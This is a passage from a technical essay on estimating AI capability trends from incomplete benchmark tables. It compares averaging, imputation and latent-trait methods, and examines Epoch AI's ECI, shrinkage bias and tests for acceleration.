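Noise can then push the estimate too high. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 takes a benchmark with a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 1. It should score 4.7%. A score 3 percentage points higher implies a difficulty of 4.5, which is 0.5 too low. A score 3 points lower implies a difficulty of 6.0, which is 1.0 too high, so equal errors in the score don't cancel out. The estimate should improve once stronger models score in the middle of the range. The fit also uses all the data together, so a model's ECI can change slightly when other models get new scores, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

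The method also counts every benchmark separately, however much it overlaps with the others. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. For example, if one test implies a capability of 2 and an equally steep one implies 3, the estimate is about 2.5. Splitting the second test raises the estimate to about 2.7.

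Learning a separate noise level for each benchmark, as the current ECI does, would fix this only if the noise came from the limited number of questions, because each half would then be noisier and get less weight. But a test with 400 questions has a sampling error of at most 2.5 points, much less than the typical error of 10 points. Most of the error probably has other causes, such as a model being unusually good at a subject, and these would affect both halves. Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. For now, "general capability" partly depends on which tests people have built, and Ho and colleagues say their own set probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning.

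### Simple averages in a simulation

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) compared item response theory with simple averages on artificial data, where the true ranking is known. Kang simulated four settings, each with 8 to 12 systems and 6 to 8 tests. In the three settings with missing scores, one mediocre system took only easy tests and the best system took mostly hard ones. The table shows how well each method's ranking matched the true one, averaged over 20 runs.

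| Simulated setting | Cells filled | Range of test difficulty | Rank correlation, simple average | Rank correlation, item response theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Among the security products, averaging moved one from third place to first because it had faced easier attacks.

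Kang then varied the share of empty cells from 0% to 70% and the range of difficulty from 0.5 to 5, giving 150 combinations with 10 systems and 10 tests each. When the gaps depended on difficulty, the correlation fell as low as 0.24 for simple averages but stayed at 0.993 or higher for item response theory. When the gaps were random, the correlation for simple averages never fell below 0.77. Simple averages are therefore least reliable when many cells are empty, tests differ greatly in difficulty, and some systems get easier tests than others, as is the case in public benchmark tables.

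The near-perfect results for item response theory are less informative. Kang generated the data from the same kind of curve that the method fits, and says that this favours the method. Each filled cell in the 150 combinations also represents 100 attempts, so there is little noise. Even the emptiest simulated table has a larger share of filled cells than most real ones. Kang also warns that scores missing not at random could still bias the estimates. Because the simulation doesn't include a table with its gaps filled, it can't show whether leaving gaps empty is better than filling them well.

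### Filling gaps in test marks

Uto and Ito (2025), in *Leveraging AI Graders for Missing Score Imputation to Achieve Accurate Ability Estimation*, did compare the two. They wanted to estimate students' ability without paying people to mark every written answer. They used three complete sets of marks on a five-point scale:

- 511 Japanese university students answering three short reading questions
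- 327 students writing three essays each
- 33 language models doing 100 writing tasks

They first estimated the ability of each student and language model from the complete marks, using a version of item response theory for graded answers, and treated these estimates as the true values. Then they deleted between 33% and 62% of the students' marks, or between 10% and 80% of the models' marks, and estimated ability again. They did this ten times for each share of deleted marks.

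Leaving the gaps empty gave more accurate estimates of ability than filling them with nearest neighbours or random forests, two standard methods that predict a missing score from the others. On the language models' scores, the accuracy of these two methods also fell faster as more scores were missing.

Filling in a missing mark can make an ability estimate worse. One student's first two marks were 4 and 5, and the hidden third was a 3. Her estimated ability was 0.35 with all three marks and 1.77 with only the first two. The nearest-neighbour method filled in the third mark as a 5, which raised the estimate to 2.35. That 5 came from the same high marks that had already pushed the estimate up, but the model counted it as new evidence. But for another student, who had only one mark left, filling by the same method brought the estimate closer to the truth.

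Uto and Ito's own method used an AI grader to read the unmarked answers and supply the missing marks. It gave the first student a 2, which brought her estimated ability to 0.09. Across all three data sets, the method had the lowest error at every level of missing marks, although its advantage over leaving the gaps empty wasn't statistically significant when only 10% of the language models' marks were missing.

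The AI grader's advantage probably came mostly from using the answers themselves, which contain information that the other marks don't. The closest equivalent for benchmark tables would be a predictor that uses a model's size or its results on individual questions. A method that uses only the score matrix can't add information about capability beyond what a good latent-trait fit already extracts from it.

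The study doesn't rule out every kind of filling. Uto and Ito didn't test low-rank methods or multiple imputation. They took the true abilities from the same statistical model they used when leaving gaps empty, which may favour that approach. They also arranged the gaps so that there was always enough overlap to link the questions, which nobody does for public benchmark scores.

### More than one ability

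The ECI can still mislead if a single number describes a model poorly. Ho and colleagues checked how well their capability estimates predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The estimates explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone. As with the correlations between benchmarks, some of this agreement probably reflects release date.

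The errors on single benchmarks show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

Epoch AI deals with this partly by publishing separate scores for particular fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its results in one field. A mathematics score of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. Epoch AI warns that these scores can't show long-term trends within a field.

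In the summer of 2026, other researchers built a Bayesian version of the ECI with four abilities per model instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights for how much it draws on each ability, and the weighted sum of a model's abilities replaces capability in the S-shaped curve. A strong ability can therefore make up for a weak one. This version also includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Most people do very well on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA Diamond, while many AI models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank people and AI models correctly on both benchmarks.

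The researchers named the four abilities fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. This is good evidence that a single ability score is not enough, but weaker evidence for these four abilities in particular. Only 6% of the table's cells are filled, and the average model or group of people has about six scores, which is very few for estimating four abilities. Without further assumptions, repeated fits produced two different sets of abilities.

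To get a consistent answer, the researchers added two assumptions. Experts had to be at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and a new model was expected to be somewhat better than its predecessor in the same family, unless the data suggested otherwise. All ten runs then found the same four abilities, although four runs still placed the groups of people differently. The second assumption builds some progress into the estimates, so any progress measured from them would partly reflect that assumption.

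Estimating several abilities also requires links between old and new models for each one. The eight benchmarks that best define "legacy QA" have no results for models released after about mid-2024, so estimates of that ability for newer models come mostly from the assumptions, and the researchers left that ability out of their forecasts.

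## What the treatment of gaps does to capability trends

A capability trend compares models from different years, which share the fewest benchmarks. The estimated speed of progress therefore depends heavily on how an analyst handles missing scores. Handling them poorly can make progress look slower or faster than it was, and can create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

### Slopes in the six-model example

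The six models in the earlier example improve by exactly one logit per release. For each treatment of the four gaps, the table below gives the models' estimated capabilities and the slope of the least-squares line through those six estimates. The slopes are calculated from the invented scores, and no study reports them.

| Treatment | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 | Slope per release |
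|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Average of the measured logits | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Benchmark averages in the gaps, then averaging | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Average distance from the benchmark averages | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Latent-trait model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |

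Averaging only the measured scores shows less than a third of the real progress, because the later models were tested on the harder benchmark. Filling each gap with the benchmark's average makes the estimated slope slightly worse, because weak and strong models then get the same filled value.

BenchPress starts from each model's average distance above or below the benchmark averages, in standard deviations. After conversion back to logits, this starting estimate recovers 54% of the true slope. The low-rank correction doesn't help, because it raises the predictions for models 3 and 4 on one benchmark and lowers them by the same amount on the other. The real BenchPress table is less extreme than this example, so less of the slope would probably be lost there.

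The error from averaging also grows as the record gets longer. Suppose each new model improves by one unit, and evaluators keep adding benchmarks, each 2 units harder than the last. Four models take each benchmark, and two of them also took the previous one. From model 5 onwards, the averages would be −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, showing no progress even though the models keep improving.

A latent-trait model gets the slope right because models 3 and 4 link the two benchmarks. If noise makes the new benchmark look 3.3 units harder than the old one instead of 3, the slope rises to 1.07. As in the earlier example of a broken chain, if models 3 and 4 are missing and the fit has a very light penalty, the other four models give a slope of 0.14.

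### How shrinkage can reverse progress

A model usually has the fewest scores just after its release, so that is when shrinkage pulls its estimate hardest toward the average. In the earlier one-factor example, the shrinkage multiplier was 0.95 for a model with twenty scores and 0.66 for a model with two. Suppose an older model has a true capability of 1.5 and twenty scores, and a newer one has a true capability of 2.0 and two scores. On average, the estimates will be 1.43 for the older model and 1.32 for the newer one, so capability appears to have fallen. A third score would raise the newer model's average estimate to about 1.48, above the older model's.

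Shrinkage would be less misleading if every model had two scores. It would pull all capability estimates toward the average by the same proportion, so the estimated slope would be 66% of the true one, but the models would stay in the right order on average. A ratio of two slopes, such as the speed of progress after a certain date divided by the speed before it, would also be unaffected. Coverage that changes over time is a more serious problem, because a drop in the number of scores per model can look like a slowdown.

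One remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average for models of its own date, using a prior that rises over time. In the example, the prior mean might be 1.5 for the older model and 2.0 for the newer one, and both estimates would then be right. But if the newer model's true capability were also 1.5, its estimate would average 1.67 with the same multipliers. The results would then show a third of the progress assumed in the prior, even though there was none.

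In general, if all models have the same multiplier, the estimated slope is

multiplier × true slope + (1 − multiplier) × slope assumed in the prior

A flat prior therefore understates progress, while a rising prior assumes part of the trend being estimated. If progress doubled from 1 to 2 units per release but the prior still assumed 1, the estimated slope for models with two scores would be 1.66, missing about a third of the speed-up.

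Estimating the prior's slope from the same scores, instead of choosing it beforehand, solves part of the problem. The analyst can then report that slope directly rather than fitting a line to the shrunken estimates. This works well for the average rate of progress over a long period, but less well for a recent change, because a straight-line prior pulls estimates for the newest models back toward the old trend until those models have enough scores to outweigh it. The current ECI avoids this problem by favouring no capability in advance, but its estimates for models with few scores are noisier.

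### When progress looks too fast

Withheld results can make the slope too steep, but only if developers become more selective over time. In the earlier example, publishing only the best two of model 4's four results raised its estimated capability from 3.0 to 3.4. If every developer had always done this, all the estimates would be 0.4 too high and the slope would stay the same. If only the developers of models 4, 5 and 6 did it, the slope in the six-model example would rise from 1 to 1.10, assuming the analyst knows the benchmarks' difficulties.

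New benchmarks can have a similar effect if the fit overestimates their difficulty, as Ho and colleagues suspect theirs does. The fit then also overestimates the capability of the first models to do well on them. In the six-model example, overestimating the new benchmark's difficulty by one unit would raise the slope to 1.23. Scores on other benchmarks would normally limit the error, and scores from later models would help correct it, but the most recent part of a trend has had the least time for such corrections.

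How analysts choose frontier models can also affect the trend. Epoch AI usually fits its trend to models whose estimated capability exceeded that of every earlier release. This tends to select models whose estimates are too high by luck. If four equally capable models come out together and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one ECI point, the highest estimate will be about one point too high on average. With ten such models, it will be about 1.5 points too high.

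A constant excess of this kind would raise the whole line without changing its slope. The slope becomes too steep if the number of competitors grows. In this example, going from one competitor to ten over two years would add about 0.8 points a year. The slope becomes too flat if the early estimates are noisier, because the early records are then inflated more. In data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026, the 90% interval is 9.3 points wide for GPT-4 and 3.2 points wide for o3, which was released two years later. These two effects oppose each other, so the direction of the bias in the real trend is hard to guess.

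Many records are also uncertain because the scores are so close. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in these data with 162.5 points, against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Claude Opus 5, at 161.6, just missed setting a record, so it doesn't affect the line.

### How stable the estimated slope is

Ho and colleagues' main estimate of the slope, 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), is based on record-setting models from 2023 onwards. To test how much it depends on their choice of benchmarks, they dropped a random set of benchmarks and refitted everything, repeating this 100 times. The median slope was 0.54, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

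This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on any single benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the gaps are harmless, because each random set has the same staircase pattern of gaps as the full table. If the fit to the full table overestimated the difficulty of new benchmarks in general, nearly all the refits would too.

Adding the data from before 2023 made a bigger difference. It lowered the slope by almost a quarter, to 0.42 units a year, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46 that barely overlaps the original one. The addition was only about 100 scores, less than a tenth of the data, but they come from the far end of the time range, where a few models can change the slope substantially.

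Progress may really have been slower before 2023, in which case the lower slope is a correct average over a longer period. Weak links between early and later benchmarks could also have made the early models look too capable. The slopes alone can't separate these explanations. Continuing the trend to October 2028 gives a forecast capability of about 4.4 units with the main data and 3.8 with the longer series, a difference of roughly a year's progress.

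When Ho and colleagues required fewer scores per model, they got more outliers, as the previous section described. An outlier usually has little effect on a trend fitted to all models. But in a frontier trend, a high outlier becomes a record and can keep later, better models out of the series until one exceeds its inflated estimate. Minimum coverage rules therefore matter more for the frontier than the small change in the overall ranking suggests.

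Errors in the slope can grow when researchers use the slope to calculate something else. Ho and colleagues, for example, convert capability into METR's time horizon. By their formula, a slope of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles about every 4.1 months, while a slope of 0.42 means it doubles about every 5.4 months.

They also estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Their formula is

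yearly reduction factor = exp(Δb / k)

Here Δb is the yearly gain in capability at fixed computing power, estimated at 0.297 units. k is the gain in capability when the logarithm of training compute rises by one, and it averages 0.168 across three families of Llama models. The result is a factor of about 6 a year. If errors in linking old and new benchmarks lowered or raised the yearly gain by 0.06 units, a tenth of the overall trend, the factor would be about 4 or 8.

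Uniform shrinkage would do no harm here, because it would reduce Δb and k by the same proportion. Linking errors would not cancel out in this way, because they mainly affect comparisons across years, while k comes from comparing models within a family. In practice, the uncertainty in k is even larger. Ho and colleagues give a range from no reduction to a factor of 50.

### Testing for an acceleration

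Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had sped up. They fitted two connected straight lines to the record-setting models, estimated the date of the break from the data, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The break came in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 was just under their threshold of 2 for detecting a speed-up. When they included data from before 2023, they found a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

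In tests on simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months of its start. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, an eightfold speed-up wasn't much easier to detect than a twofold one.

The method also raised many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one. Someone who thought a doubling was 20% likely should then be about 40% sure of it after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for further investigation. In their shorter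 online summary, they call the detection reliable and leave out the false alarms.

The false-alarm rate might be even higher with real gaps. Every simulated model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, whatever their dates. With the researchers' example setting of 600 models, any two benchmarks, even one from 2020 and one from 2029, would have about 37 models in common before the removal of extreme scores. The simulation therefore doesn't show how the method performs on a staircase-shaped table, where few models link older benchmarks to newer ones.

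When only a few models link two benchmarks, noise in their scores can make steady progress appear to accelerate. In the six-model example, suppose again that noise raises model 4's logit on the old benchmark from 2 to 2.2, and that the analyst lets the benchmarks have different slopes. Between models 3 and 4, the logit now rises by 1.2 on the old benchmark and by 1 on the new one. On a scale fixed by the old benchmark, each logit gained on the new one therefore counts as 1.2 units. The six estimated capabilities are 0, 1, 2, 3.2, 4.4 and 5.6, so progress appears to speed up by 20% after model 3 because of one noisy score.

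### Epoch AI's later trend estimates

Epoch AI has repeated the analysis on its index several times. In one analysis, with data going back to December 2021, it estimated that the frontier advanced by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It warned that its estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found slopes equivalent to about 8 and 16 ECI points a year. The results agree well, as expected, because they come from largely the same data.

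In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight shapes of trend, from a straight line to curves that reach infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each shape to earlier data and measured how well it predicted the following six months, using the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the researchers couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

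They also built the frontier series in four ways:

- the models that set a record on release
- the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next

Counting releases can make more frequent releases look like faster progress, a problem the smooth series addresses. All four ECI series led to the same broad conclusions, so the choice of frontier is unlikely to have created the acceleration. But all four use the same capability estimates and would share any error in them.

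METR's time horizon comes from its own set of software tasks, so it doesn't depend on linking dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, a smaller acceleration than the 90% it found for the ECI. Progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate. The researchers suggest that this test, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, may not reward what developers have recently trained for. They also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Together, the measures make it likely that progress really did speed up in 2024, at least in programming and mathematics, but it's unclear by how much.

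The newest figures use ECI data from September 2026 and exclude models from before 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. There is also a jump of about 4.7 points between the two lines on the day reasoning models arrived. If the trend continues, a model that sets a record at the end of 2026 should score about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176.

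The figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, almost a year before the next of the ten record-setters on the non-reasoning line. GPT-4's score is also the least certain of the early ones. Refitting the line with Epoch AI's published scores gives the following results, the last two of which Epoch AI doesn't report.

| Treatment of GPT-4 | Non-reasoning trend, points a year | Reasoning trend divided by it |
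|---|---|---|
| Central estimate, 126.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Lower end of its 90% interval, 120.8 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Left out | 10.8 | 1.3 |

Leaving GPT-4 out also removes a period in which progress may really have been slow. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, over three times as long as any later model. So 10.8 isn't a better estimate than 6.4, but the ratio depends on one model whose capability is uncertain by several points. The jump in September 2024 is more robust, since it is between 4.7 and 4.9 points in all three versions. Epoch AI allows for uncertain scores by refitting the trend on 500 resampled versions of the index, though this can't correct an error that all 500 share.

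Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 ECI points. The two models came out less than 14 months apart, so progress between them is 17.7 points a year by definition. If poor links led to an underestimate of the underlying gap between them, all other gaps would look too large in ECI points. The ratio of the two trends would stay the same, but "14 points a year" would represent a different amount of progress.

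Refitting the index can also change the scores of old models. The September data give GPT-5.2 a score of 153.3, while an undated page, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, gives it 155. The difference equals about six weeks of progress at the current rate. The same page lists a best score of 173, slightly above the range that the September trend implies for early October 2026. Part of that excess may come from the refit, so it would be premature to call it an acceleration before refitting the trend on the same version of the index.

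### Trends that other people build on the index

Companies have also begun to publish similar indices. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) lists an "Anthropic ECI" with scores for ten models, led by Claude Mythos Preview at 159.2. A developer is well placed to avoid gaps because it can run any test on its own models, including those it no longer sells. However, outsiders can't check the links between benchmarks unless the developer publishes the scores behind the index. The score of 159.2 is also comparable with Epoch AI's figures only if both indices fix their scales in the same way.

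Ten models are enough to estimate an average slope but not to detect a modest change in it. Suppose the models are released at equal intervals over two years and scatter around a straight line with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about the same as the record-setters on Epoch AI's reasoning trend. The slope would then have a standard error of 0.6 points a year, and the difference between the slopes of the first five and last five models would have a standard error of 2.4. If the trend were 14 points a year, the slope would have to change by about a third for the difference to reach two standard errors. Errors shared by several models would add to the uncertainty.

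*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how far the models tested in academic papers lagged behind the best model available at the time. The median gap across 12,668 papers was 10.45 ECI points, and it was growing by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). The interval doesn't account for uncertainty in the ECI scale itself. If the index overstates recent progress relative to earlier progress, some of the growth in the gap comes from the scale. Gringras and Salahshoor also used two other capability measures as a check.

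Their study also had to impute missing test dates, because most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. At 14 points a year, that is a lag of three months instead of nine. If the imputed dates are too late, they make the lag look too long, because the frontier advanced in the meantime. But imputation may not explain the whole difference, since researchers who state their dates may also take more care to test up-to-date models.

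### The missing experiment

None of these sensitivity checks compares the trend from a table with gaps to the trend from the same table when complete. The deletion test proposed earlier for the general factor could make that comparison if the analyst checked which treatment of the gaps recovers the original slope.

The main obstacle is finding a complete table that covers enough years. Yao and colleagues' nearly complete results cover only 18 frontier models, and Zhu's 96 complete rows cover only 12 benchmarks. Researchers could build a suitable table from open models, since anyone with the weights can still run them. In Epoch AI's data, these models range from LLaMA-65B, released in February 2023 with an ECI of 110, to GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 with an ECI of 152. Running 40 of them on 20 benchmarks with the same set-up would take 800 evaluations. The benchmarks would have to include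 both old, easy tests and new, hard ones, with enough questions to distinguish models that score near 0% or 100%.

The analyst would first fit a latent-trait model to the complete table and record the slope of the capability trend, both for all models and for record-setters. They would then match each model and benchmark with one of similar age and coverage in a public table, such as Epoch AI's, and delete each score whose counterpart in the public table is missing. Next, they would apply averaging, BenchPress, multiple imputation with and without release dates, and a latent-trait model to the same incomplete table, and estimate the slope again with each. Repeating this with many different matches would show how far each treatment's slope is from the original on average and how much it varies.

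A useful control would delete the same number of cells at random. In the six-model example, simple averaging gives a slope of 0.31 with the staircase, but it would give 1 on average with random gaps, provided every model kept at least one score. A method that passes a test with random gaps can therefore still fail badly on real ones. The difference between the two results would show how much of the error comes from the pattern of the gaps.

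The analyst could use the same table to test the effect of withheld results by deleting additional scores that fall below what the model's other results predict, first at a constant rate and then at a rate that rises with release date. Only the rising rate should make the slope too steep.

It could also give a more realistic false-alarm rate for acceleration tests if the analyst checked how often the incomplete tables show a break that the complete one doesn't. The analyst could create a known speed-up by halving the time between releases after a chosen date and leaving the scores as they are. This would double the slope after that date, and the analyst could count how many months of new models each method needs to detect the change.
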